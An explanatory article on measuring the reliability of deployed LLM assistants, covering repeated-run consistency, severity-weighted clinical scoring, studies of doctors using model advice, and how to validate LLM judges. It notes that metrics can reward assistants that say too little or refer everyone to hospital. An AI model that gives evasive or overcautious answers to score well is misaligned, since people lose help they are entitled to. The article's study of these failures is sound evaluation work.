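The same arithmetic applies when eight customers ask the same question only if the errors are independent, and often they aren't. Two assistants could both average 95% on 100 test questions, with the first always failing the same five and getting the other 95 right, and the second having a 5% chance of failing any question each time. A single run would give both a score of about 95%. If the shop asks every question eight times, the first assistant gets all eight answers right on 95 questions, and the second does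 so on only about 66.

In general, if p_i is the chance of a right answer to question i, then

average accuracy = the average of p_i

share of questions right eight times in a row = the average of p_i^8

Most real assistants will fall between the two examples. If repeated runs of a question are independent and the first figure is 95%, the second can be no lower than 66%.

The first assistant is easier to manage because the shop can find the five questions it gets wrong and either fix the answers or send those questions to staff. The second can fail today on a question it passed in every check yesterday. Evaluators can tell the two apart only by running each test question several times, and they should report the share of questions answered correctly every time alongside the average.

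Users also word the same problem differently. For NOHARM, a test of medical advice, Wu and colleagues had specialists pick ten changes to each of the 100 cases that should not affect the recommendations, such as an extra item of medical history. This made 1,000 variants, or 1,100 tasks with the originals. Every model did worse on the variants. Part of the drop comes from the measure, which takes a model's worst score across the versions of a case, so it can fall but not rise as versions are added. The comparison between systems is more informative, and it shows that scores fell less for the specialised clinical tools than for the general-purpose models.

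### How many clean tests show that a failure is rare

Suppose the hospital tests its assistant on 100 cases and sees no dangerous recommendations. If the true rate of such recommendations is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n. With 100 cases, the hospital can therefore conclude only that the rate is probably below 3%.

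To show that the failure rate is below 0.1%, the hospital needs about 3,000 cases without a failure. If one case fails, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of cases, so the hospital would need about 4,700 cases with no second failure to support the same claim.

These numbers hold only if the grader notices every failure. The judge in the shop's calibration table had a specificity of 0.60, so it missed 40% of bad replies. If it missed dangerous ones at the same rate, the hospital would need 5,000 passes instead of 3,000 to support a claim of 0.1%. An even less sensitive method, such as waiting for users to complain, would require far more.

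They also assume that the cases are independent, which reworded versions of one case are not. Wu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85 between results within a case. A standard correction divides the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of versions of each case and r is the correlation between their results. With 11 versions of each case, NOHARM's 1,100 tasks estimate an average about as precisely as 116 to 183 independent tasks would. Reworded versions are useful for testing consistency, but a hospital can't reach 3,000 clean cases by rewording 300.

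A deployer that can't collect thousands of cases can still search for rare failures, for example by writing questions about drugs that are dangerous together. This finds more failures per hour than random sampling, but it doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary use because the questions aren't typical of what users ask.

### Giving worse errors more weight

A clinical answer may be only partly right, whereas the answers discussed so far were treated as either right or wrong. It may recommend ten things, of which eight are sensible, one is pointless and one is dangerous, and it may leave out something vital. NOHARM scores each action separately and gives more weight to those where a mistake would do more harm.

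For the 100 cases, Wu and colleagues collected 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more means the action is appropriate and leaving it out could do harm. A score of 3 or less means the action itself could do harm, and 4 to 6 means the benefit is uncertain. The further a score is from the middle of the scale, the more severe the possible harm.

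| Rating | Mistake | Potential harm | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Leaving the action out | Severe | 24 |
| 8 | Leaving the action out | Moderate | 8 |
| 7 | Leaving the action out | Mild | 1 |
| 4–6 | Neither | Uncertain | 1/3 |
| 3 | Recommending the action | Mild | 1 |
| 2 | Recommending the action | Moderate | 8 |
| 1 | Recommending the action | Severe | 24 |

An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it so. Otherwise it drops to the next level down. An LLM then matches the actions in each response to this list, and three formulas turn the matches into scores:

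precision = weight of the recommended actions that are appropriate / weight of all the recommended actions on the list

recall = weight of the appropriate actions that the response recommends / weight of all the appropriate actions

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision falls when a response recommends something it shouldn't, and recall falls when it leaves something out. F1 is high only when both are.

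In an invented case, four actions are appropriate, with weights of 24, 8, 1 and 1. Response A recommends all but the vital one, which weighs 24. Response B recommends the two heaviest, omits the other two, and adds a mildly inappropriate test.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted precision | 3/3 = 1.00 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Unweighted recall | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Unweighted F1 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
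| Weighted precision | 10/10 = 1.00 | 32/33 = 0.97 |
| Weighted recall | 10/34 = 0.29 | 32/34 = 0.94 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.45 | 0.96 |

A looks much better without weights, but B does with them, as a doctor would expect. A has perfect precision either way, because everything it recommends is correct. A metric that penalises only wrong statements rewards saying too little, and a response containing only one safe platitude would also score 1.00.

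Most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions. Doing nothing involves no false statements, but it carried more potential for severe harm than any model's advice. Many checks for "hallucinations", meaning invented facts, cover only what a response contains, so a deployer who relies on them can make an assistant look safer by making it less useful.

A metric can also reward too much caution. If it were based on recall alone, it would give top marks to an assistant that told everyone to go to hospital. In *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) argue that a metric for deciding how urgently patients need care should penalize a missed catastrophe more heavily than a false alarm, but must also count unnecessary referrals, which crowd emergency departments and lead to further tests.

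The share of omissions in NOHARM may be somewhat inflated. Wu and colleagues found that their strict automated grader often marked an action as missing when the response only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might do without writing down. The cases also came from one academic medical centre. Wu and colleagues say the rates describe performance against their rubric and do not estimate how often patients would be harmed.

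The weights need the most care. Wu and colleagues tried many combinations and chose 1, 8 and 24 because small changes to these values hardly affected the ranking of models. This is a sensible way to build a leaderboard, but it doesn't mean that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one. A hospital that copied the weights would be using numbers that aren't based on harm to its patients.

The shop can set its own weights by asking the returns manager to make trade-offs. If the manager would accept ten buried answers to avoid one false announcement of a refund, the refund error gets a weight of 10 and the buried answer a weight of 1. Suppose a wrong deadline and a wrongly decided case each get 5, and asking again for an order number gets 1. Applied to the errors in the manager's 100 conversations, this gives:

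| Error | Count | Weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong deadline | 14 | 5 | 70 |
| False announcement of a refund | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| Decides a case that the policy leaves open | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Answer buried or missing | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| Asks again for the order number | 8 | 1 | 8 |

Buried answers fall from second place to fourth. The order of the top two is less certain, since a weight of 12 for the refund error would reverse it. The shop should try a few plausible sets of weights and treat a decision as settled only if it stays the same under all of them. It should also report the number of severe errors separately, because enough small successes can hide severe errors in any weighted average.

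### When a doctor uses the advice

A hospital AI assistant advises a doctor, who may catch its mistakes or ignore its good suggestions. Wu and colleagues tested this with 101 American doctors, mostly in general and emergency medicine. Each doctor wrote plans for six NOHARM cases: two with ordinary references and no AI, two with a chat assistant running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The order varied at random, and the same rubric and automated grader scored all 606 plans.

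Doctors scored higher on average when they could use AI, but still scored below the best models working alone. In the chat records, GPT-5.4 often suggested an appropriate action that the doctor left out. If the doctors had adopted all its suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4's own advice, so the doctors and the model each caught things the other missed.

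The study measured written plans, so we don't know how the patients would have fared. It is still good evidence that a doctor using a model can score differently from the model alone. The hospital needs both scores, since a tool's advice can improve without changing what doctors do.

### A high average that hid harmful advice

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, added a button to its medical records system that sent the clinician's notes on a patient to GPT-4o for advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had a panel of Kenyan doctors review 1,469 uses of the button at 16 clinics in 2024.

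The doctors reviewed 1,469 responses and judged that 1,455 of them (99%) fully or mostly followed local guidelines. They also found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 responses (7.8%). Only 14 responses did not follow the guidelines, so at least 101 of the potentially harmful ones must have been counted as following them. A response can mostly follow a guideline and still recommend the wrong drug, which was the most common problem. A hospital that measured only agreement with guidelines would have missed most of the potentially harmful responses.

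Clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 cases (58%). Their own notes had raised safety concerns in 547 cases before they consulted the tool, and its advice fully or partly removed the risk in only 118 of those (22%). Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. The two percentages come from different sets of cases, so the gap is hard to interpret, but the study does not support the idea that a clinician reviewing the advice will catch most of the errors.

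The 7.8% figure includes many minor or debatable concerns. The doctors rated 78 of the 115 responses as minor concerns and 37 as major. One evaluator was responsible for 10 of the major ratings, and a later audit found that many of those were judgement calls, often about the tool endorsing a mistake already in the clinician's notes. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result.

Evidence also suggests that the tool helps. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by Penda Health and OpenAI, compared visits with and without a later version of the tool, 39,849 in all, and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors with it. But fewer errors need not mean healthier patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial at the same clinics, found that treatment failed within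 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate slightly favoured the tool, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

The trial analysed 9,347 patients and found no sign that the tool caused serious harm, but it was too small to rule out rare harms. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that it could take more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in events such as deaths and hospital admissions. Detecting a difference between two small rates takes many more cases than putting an upper limit on one rate, which is all the 3/n rule does. Most hospitals will never have that many patients, so they have to rely on grading the advice itself, even though doctors disagree on the grades.

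### The same answer can be riskier for some users

A general suggestion to cut calories may be fine for most people who want to lose weight but dangerous for someone with a history of anorexia. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much a person's circumstances change the safety of an answer. They collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to common questions about health and money. Professionals in both fields wrote profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, illness and isolation. An LLM judge then rated how safe each answer was, first without a profile and then for each person.

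A judge without a profile of the person rated the answers about 5 out of 7 on average, or "safe". The same answers averaged about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", when the profile described someone highly vulnerable. Kempermann and colleagues then added up to five facts about the person to the question so that the models could take them into account. Ratings for the most vulnerable people rose to almost 4, still about a point below what a judge without the profile would give.

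Nobody checked the judge's ratings against those of human experts, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A judge given details of someone's debts and illnesses may lower its rating partly because the description sounds worrying. The direction of the gap is plausible, though, and was the same for all three models in both subjects.

An overall average can easily hide such a gap. If one user in ten is highly vulnerable and gets answers rated 3, while everyone else gets answers rated 5, the average is still 4.8. The hospital should therefore report results separately for groups such as patients with kidney disease, for whom ordinary doses can be too high. The 3/n rule then applies to each group, so 3,000 clean cases that include only 60 kidney patients provide very little evidence about kidney patients. The shop's risks vary less, but a wrong deadline for a $2,000 laptop is worse than one for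 a pair of socks, so it could use a higher k for expensive items.

### Can an LLM judge tell which errors are worse?

The limited evidence so far is not encouraging for deployers who want an LLM judge to decide how serious each error is, instead of setting weights themselves. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 25 Chinese university students and several LLMs to rate the same picture descriptions from 0 to 100. Each description had one mistake, in a person's age, gender, clothing type or clothing colour.

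The students thought gender errors were the worst, followed by errors in colour, age and clothing type. When they could see the picture, they gave descriptions with the wrong colour an average of about 33 points and those with the wrong age about 53. GPT-4o gave the two about the same score, 48 and 46. Only one model, ByteDance's Doubao, ranked the four kinds of error in the same order as the students, and it separated them less clearly.

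People don't fully agree on this either. In an earlier study with a similar design, participants judged colour errors to be the worst. We can't infer much about drugs or refunds from either ranking, and these models are no longer current. The clinical evidence doesn't fill the gap. The review behind MedJUDGE, a proposed framework for using LLM judges in medicine, covered 49 healthcare studies, and none tested whether a judge could tell minor errors from life-threatening ones.

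It is safer to have people who know the consequences decide in advance how much each type of error counts, and to have the judge check only whether the error is present. The shop's judge would flag a reply that announced a refund that had not gone out, and a fixed table would supply the weight of 10. People can also change the weights without running the judge again.

### Limits on a judge's own errors

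The stakes also affect how far a deployer can trust the judge. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a maximum error rate for each of three levels of clinical risk. These limits apply to the whole judging system, which may include several judges, not to the assistant being tested.

| Level of risk | Example | Maximum error rate of the judging system | If the system exceeds it |
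|---|---|---|---|
| Low: no direct effect on patients | Summarising research papers | 0.30 | Report the error rate |
| Moderate: a person checks everything before use | Summarising records for a clinician | 0.10 | Use more varied judges, fewer stages or human checks |
| High: directly informs care | Medication safety alerts | 0.05 | Redesign the system |

A chain of judges can exceed these limits quickly. If each of k judges is wrong with probability p and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

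1 − (1 − p)^k

Three judges that are each wrong 15% of the time give 39%, which is above even the limit for low-risk uses. To stay under 5%, each would have to be wrong less than 1.7% of the time. (Li and colleagues say that correlated errors make this worse, but their own formula gives a lower figure, because correlated errors tend to fall on the same cases.)

Correlated errors weaken a majority vote. If three judges each had a 15% error rate and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be wrong about 6% of the time. With a correlation of 0.6, which Li and colleagues assume for judges from the same family of models, it would be wrong about 11% of the time. Using three similar models instead of one therefore costs three times as much and removes only about a quarter of the errors.

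Li and colleagues warn that the three limits are starting points that still need testing on real clinical tasks. The limit of 0.30 comes from how often doctors disagreed with each other in one benchmark. The other two are stricter versions of it that were not derived separately, so the three limits should not be quoted as standards.

Like raw agreement, a single error rate can make a judge look better than it is when bad responses are rare. If only 4% of an assistant's answers are bad, a judge that passes everything has a 4% error rate, which meets even the strictest limit. The hospital should instead set a minimum for specificity and measure it on severe errors in particular.

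### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. The article doesn't specify what percentage is appropriate. In the instructions for use, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must state how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was measured.

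Medical software is generally high-risk under the EU AI Act if an outside body must assess it before sale, while an assistant that handles product returns normally isn't. As passed in 2024, the Act applied its duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to the uses it lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively, so the current consolidated text is a safer source for a provider's deadline than the original.

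EU medical device rules require software to be repeatable and reliable and to perform in line with its intended use, with risks that are acceptable given its benefits. In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally has to give the FDA reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective for its intended use. In its guidance on planned changes to AI devices, the FDA also asks makers to specify in advance how they will test each change and what result will count as a pass.

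The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by NIST, the US standards agency, advises organisations to report accuracy together with details of a test that represents the conditions of use. It leaves them to decide how much risk they will tolerate.

None of these texts sets a general accuracy threshold, so the hospital or its supplier has to choose one and be able to defend it. They could start by recording how they chose the penalty for a wrong answer, the severity weights and the number of clean cases. The shop has no accuracy figure to declare, but it may still have to pay if its assistant misleads a customer, as Air Canada had to.

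## How is an automated evaluator checked against human judgment?

The shop compared a judge with a calibration set of 200 human labels and treated every label as correct. Some of those labels will be wrong, and others will be for replies that sensible people could grade either way. The shop needs a rough idea of how common each kind is before it blames the judge for a disagreement.

### Collecting the labels

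Suppose the returns manager and two experienced colleagues separately label the same 100 replies, using written guidelines that define every criterion and give a passing and a failing example. They don't see each other's labels, the judge's verdict or which version of the assistant wrote the reply. A person who sees "fail" beside a reply will look for the fault, which will make the judge seem more accurate than it is.

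Afterwards the raters discuss the replies they labeled differently and agree on a final label for each, which is called adjudication. The shop should also keep the original labels, because they show how often careful people disagree.

Experts who accept the same rubric can still apply it differently. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 consultations from the health benchmark HealthBench to Japanese medicine. Two physicians who had not worked on a case reviewed its criteria without knowing whether each one was a plain translation, an LLM's adaptation or a specialist's rewrite. Both approved 93.6% of the criteria. But when they judged whether an LLM's response met the criteria, they agreed on only 75.6% of 911 verdicts (kappa 0.51). A group centred on physicians then settled the differences.

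The shop's judge had a similar kappa, 0.59, even though it agreed with people 88% of the time. A judge that matched one of these physicians three-quarters of the time would do about as well as the other physician.

Experts also fall short of each other's rubrics. For *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, physicians wrote answers to 285 cases, and a separate group of physicians graded them against 30 criteria per case. The answers met 34% of the criteria on average, or about ten of the 30. The benchmark leaves out cases on which LLMs had scored above 50%, so these were probably harder than usual, and busy doctors may not write down what they take for granted. Still, a hospital that expected its assistant to meet 90% of a rubric like this would be asking for something its own doctors don't do. (Ten out of 30 is no safety standard either, as the researchers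 point out.)

A deployer who borrows a rubric from elsewhere still has to check it against human judgment. When Hisada and colleagues graded the same LLM responses with translated criteria and then with the Japanese versions, the verdict changed on 17.7% of the criteria they had modified, compared with 7.3% when they graded again using the same criteria.

### Why raters disagree

Careless raters contradict themselves, so the shop can catch them by having raters score ten of the replies twice. When the problem is missing expertise, the specialists agree with each other but not with the other raters. In the hospital, junior doctors might disagree about a dose that every pharmacist would reject. Adding more junior doctors would average out their random errors, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that most of them make.

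Other disagreements persist among careful, qualified people because the question has more than one defensible answer. The usual practice is to take a majority vote and call the result the "gold label". *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can mislead a deployer about which LLM judge is best.

Imagine that 100 employees consider whether a reply is too curt. Thirty think that only "yes" is reasonable, 30 think that only "no" is, and 40 could accept either. If the form allows one answer, those 40 have to pick, so

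share answering "yes" = share who accept only "yes" + share who accept both × chance that they then pick "yes"

If 30% of employees accept only "yes" and 40% accept both answers, the gold label depends on how the second group chooses. If they usually give the assistant the benefit of the doubt and pick "yes" only 10% of the time, the total is 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.1 = 34%, and the gold label is "no". A judge with the same mix of assessments that picks "yes" 90% of the time when both answers are reasonable will say "yes" 66% of the time. It looks wrong, even though it assesses the reply just as the employees do. A judge that assesses the reply quite differently could look right because it happens to choose as people do when both answers are reasonable.

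Guerdan and colleagues tested this with five commercial LLMs that rated how toxic online comments were. The usual methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one the researchers selected after allowing for ambiguity. Toxicity is an unusually disputed quality, and their model assumes that all raters make mistakes equally often, so the loss could be much smaller elsewhere. The problem should hardly affect the shop's deadline criterion, since the policy gives one right date.

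The remedy is to let raters tick every answer they find reasonable, or to add an option such as "could go either way" and tell them when to use it. The deployer can then record the share of raters who chose each answer and decide what share counts as a failure. The shop might fail a reply if half the raters would fail it, and the hospital might treat advice as unsafe if one doctor in five considers it unsafe.

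### The Alternative Annotator Test

Physicians agree on three-quarters of verdicts, which gives the hospital a sense of what to expect from a judge but no rule for accepting or rejecting one. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes such a rule. The test checks whether using the LLM is as good a choice as recruiting another person, given that the LLM is cheaper. It needs at least three people and typically 50 to 100 items.

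1. Leave out one person. For each item, work out how many of the remaining people gave the same label as the judge, and how many gave the same label as the person left out.
2. Find the share of items on which the judge matched the others at least as well as the person did, and the share on which the person matched them at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the person's share to reflect the cost of human labels. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
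4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's reduced share.
5. Repeat this for every person, and correct for the fact that several tests give several chances of a fluke.
6. Pass the judge if it wins against at least half of the people.

The statistic in step 4 is

t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

where d is the person's share minus the judge's, s is the standard deviation of the differences on individual items, and n is the number of items. A large negative t favours the judge.

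Here is an invented result for the shop's three raters and 100 replies, with pass-or-fail labels.

| Person left out | Judge closer to the others | Person closer | Tied | p-value with ε = 0.2 | p-value with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 12 | 16 | 72 | 0.002 | 0.13 |
| First colleague | 7 | 16 | 77 | 0.011 | 0.42 |
| Second colleague | 2 | 16 | 82 | 0.07 | 0.84 |

With three people, the correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.009, the next with 0.018 and the largest with 0.027. If the shop counts its staff as experts and sets ε at 0.2, the judge wins against the manager and the first colleague, so it passes. If ε is 0.1, the judge fails because it doesn't win against any of the three.

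The allowance for experts is generous. This judge contradicted a unanimous panel on 16 of the 100 replies and still passed. The number 16 repeats because, with three raters and two possible labels, a person can be closer to the others than the judge is only when all three people agree and the judge differs. Calderon and colleagues give experts the largest allowance because their time costs the most, but this makes the test easiest to pass in fields such as medicine, where a wrong verdict can do the most harm. They suggest that high-stakes users require the judge to win against more than half of the people. The hospital should also choose a smaller ε, based on the possible consequences of the judge's errors.

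Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models that were current in 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets ranging from restaurant reviews to images of skin lesions. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. The exception was MT-Bench, the source of the well-known figure of 85% agreement between GPT-4 and people. The experts in that dataset agreed with each other only moderately, and each had labelled about 80 items, so even a good judge would have struggled to pass. A failure means that the evidence doesn't justify replacing people with the model, but it doesn't show that the model is a bad judge.

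The results also varied within a single dataset. On the skin lesions, every model that could process images passed the test on colour features but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. The shop should therefore run the test separately for each criterion it wants a judge to grade.

### A newer test with newer models

The Alternative Annotator Test needs the same people to label all the items, which many organisations can't arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the LLM's label, and checks whether the three labels still agree about as well as before. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two raters and for ordered scores.

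By default, the LLM may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If alpha among people is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so the margin is 0.04. The LLM passes if alpha with its labels is significantly above 0.56.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With one standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). With each model's best prompt, they passed in 47%, though choosing the best of up to five prompts on the test data inflates this figure. Many of the failures came from small open models. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt, but the two GPT-5.6 versions passed on only about half of the datasets they were tested on.

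The results depended heavily on the task. Every judge passed when labeling the sentiment of restaurant reviews. On a dataset about loneliness, agreement among people had an alpha of 0.90, and replacing one label in three with an LLM's reduced it to 0.61 at best. A strong general model may therefore be a poor substitute for people on a particular task, even one that people find easy.

Passing the test means little when people barely agree, because the margin grows with human disagreement. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. The test did well on one image dataset with known right answers. It passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

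Neither test replaces the calibration table, because about 100 items are often enough to pass, and those items may include no dangerous answers. A high pass rate on such items also does not ensure that a judge will rank two assistants correctly.

### Consistency and bias

In October 2026, Google published guidance on auditing LLM judges. According to Lagonsin's *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (2026), the guidance has three parts: checking that a judge gives the same output the same score each time, comparing its verdicts with experts' verdicts using a measure that corrects for chance, and using several judges. The first check is the cheapest because it needs no human labels, but a good result is easy to overinterpret.

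In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two LLM judges score 300 answers three times each. Llama 3 8B gave the same score every time for 97% of the answers, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 92%. But their scores correlated only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average of nine human raters. The human raters had an average correlation of 0.97 with each other, which is remarkably high for scores out of 100. Both judges were also too lenient, by 23 and 10 points. They are small, older models, and the answers came from a very weak model, so newer judges may do much better. Even with a newer judge, though, getting the same score on every run doesn't show that the score is accurate, because the judge may be repeating an error. If the scores vary between runs, the rubric is probably unclear.

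*The Stability Trap* (2026), which tested judges that check whether a model followed its instructions, found that high agreement on yes-or-no verdicts often hid failures in the judges' reasoning. For example, a judge might correctly pass a reply about headphones, but only because it sounds confident. The same judge would also pass a confident reply that is wrong, so someone should read the reasons for a sample of verdicts.

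Google's guidance also lists several features that can wrongly sway a judge. A deployer can test for each one using replies it already has.

| What sways the judge | Test | Remedy | Limit of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of two responses | Swap them and see whether the winner changes | Count a win only if it holds in both orders | Doubles the cost and leaves some pairs undecided |
| Length | Add sentences that say nothing new | State what the answer must contain, and tell the judge to ignore the rest | A longer answer may really be better, so a flat penalty for length can reward omissions |
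| Formatting and polish | Grade the same text with and without headings and lists | Remove formatting before grading | Some formatting helps the reader |
| Coming from a related model | Compare the judge's pass rate with people's for each model | Use a judge from another developer | Models from different developers can share errors |

Order and length tend to affect stronger judges less, but they still have some effect. The shop avoids order effects by grading one reply at a time. Length and polish can still affect its judge, particularly if one prompt asks about every criterion, because a well-written reply may get credit for accuracy too. In its guidance, Google calls this a halo effect and suggests a separate evaluator for each criterion.

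A judge's overall verdict can also be inconsistent with the scores it gave on each part of a rubric. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) measured this inconsistency and found that many widely used judges did not apply the rubric faithfully. The shop avoids this problem because its judge answers only yes-or-no questions and a fixed table supplies the weights, though the judge can still misread an individual criterion.

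### What the judge needs to see

Withholding evidence from an automated judge may reduce its accuracy more than choosing the wrong model. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant found three passages and replied that they did not give enough information, although one gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply missed the error in three attempts, but caught it once it had the passages.

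Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on a benchmark of statements that should follow from a source, both with and without access to that source. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored 0.57 to 0.59 without the source and 0.78 to 0.80 with it. Access to the source made a much larger difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

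With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge found 98% of the errors it found with the full source. Giving it a plausible but wrong document raised the number of false complaints about correct answers by about two-thirds. Stating what the answer had to do reduced false complaints, as did asking the judge to cite a numbered sentence for each complaint.

A reference answer helped when a question had a single right answer. But for news summaries, giving the judge a correct reference summary along with the article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article alone, probably because a good summary can differ from the reference in many ways and the judge treats those differences as errors. The shop can therefore give its judge the correct deadline, but for an ambiguous return it should supply the relevant policy paragraph and the order record instead of a reference reply.

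Complaints from a judge that lacks this material can also make an assistant's answers worse. In one test, when an LLM revised its answers using comments from a judge that had not seen the instructions, the share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%. When the researchers told it to revise without giving it any comments, it met 87%. Most judges in use see at least the user's request, but comments from a judge that saw the request without the detailed constraints did nearly as much harm.

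Kumar and colleagues recorded their predictions in advance, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met their criterion. Their theory of why judges fail is therefore weakly supported, but the effect of supplying the source was large and held for all three judges.

### Panels and fitted judges

A majority vote does little to correct errors that judges share, but a different voting rule may do better. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, used 14 LLMs to check feedback on 366 faulty Python programs. A majority vote reduced the worst-case error only from 17.6% to 14.8%. A rule that rejected feedback when at least four judges objected reduced it to 2.8%.

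The veto probably worked because the judges were too lenient. If they had been too strict, the veto would have increased the error, so a deployer needs human labels to know which rule to use. AICET got the lowest error, 1.2%, from a statistical correction fitted to about 200 hours of human labelling.

Another option is to adjust the judge to match the organisation's labels, most simply by putting a few labelled examples in its prompt. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, four examples improved nearly all the judges. For the newer models that Omar and colleagues tested, the overall pass rate was 35% with examples and 37% without. The shop should try adding examples, but check the result on replies that it didn't use as examples.

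An organisation with thousands of human labels can use them to bring an automated judge's scores closer to human ratings. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) does this with soft prompt tuning, using online-shop chatbot replies that three people had each rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The method leaves the judge model unchanged and adds 32 artificial "words" before its prompt. Each "word" is a list of numbers, which training adjusts until the judge's scores come close to the average human rating.

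The researchers tuned four open models for each of the three qualities, and all 12 tuned judges agreed with people better than the same model did untuned with a short rubric. A tuned Qwen 3.5 9B, which is small enough to run locally, also beat GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra on all three qualities. But the GPT models had only the short rubric, and the researchers tuned each judge in two ways and reported whichever version did better on the test data.

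Much of the gain was also available without training. On toxicity, the untuned Qwen 9B had an alpha of −0.40 with the short rubric, which is worse than chance. Given the full guidelines written for the human raters, it reached 0.76. Llama 3.1 8B seems to have read part of the scale backwards, since reversing its scores raised its alpha from −0.54 to 0.39. On this scale a 5 meant that the reply was not toxic, which is easy to get wrong. A deployer should therefore give the judge the raters' own guidelines and check the direction of the scale before it considers training. (The longer guidelines helped less reliably for bias and personalisation.)

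Tuning took 9,615 replies with three ratings each, which is more than most teams could collect. Training on the average rating also hides the disagreements between raters that Guerdan and colleagues want to preserve. The artificial words work only with the model they were trained with, so changing the model means training them again.

### When to check again

A judge that passes its checks can become less accurate as the assistant changes. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a hard maths problem, using solutions from older, weaker models. When the judges assessed solutions from newer, stronger models, all nine combinations of model and training method lost accuracy, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

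Retraining the judges on solutions from the newer models improved their accuracy on those solutions by 0.3 to 7.6 points. On the older solutions, they did about as well as before, with changes between −3.3 and +2.1 points. So a deployer that retrains its judge can probably regrade old responses with the new version to keep its scores comparable.

New questions were a bigger problem than new models. In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges did worse on questions that were not in their training data, by up to 10 points. The judges were small models trained for maths, so the size of the drop may differ for a large model that follows a written rubric. But the results suggest that the shop should recheck its judge when customers start asking about something new, such as a trade-in scheme, even if the assistant hasn't changed.

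The shop should also recheck after it changes the assistant's model or prompt, the rubric, or the judge. If the judge changes, the shop can run the old and new versions on the same labelled replies, just as it regrades old replies under a new rubric. If the assistant changes, the old replies no longer represent what customers see, so people have to label new ones. Regular checks are sensible even without a known change, because a provider may update a model that the shop uses over the internet.

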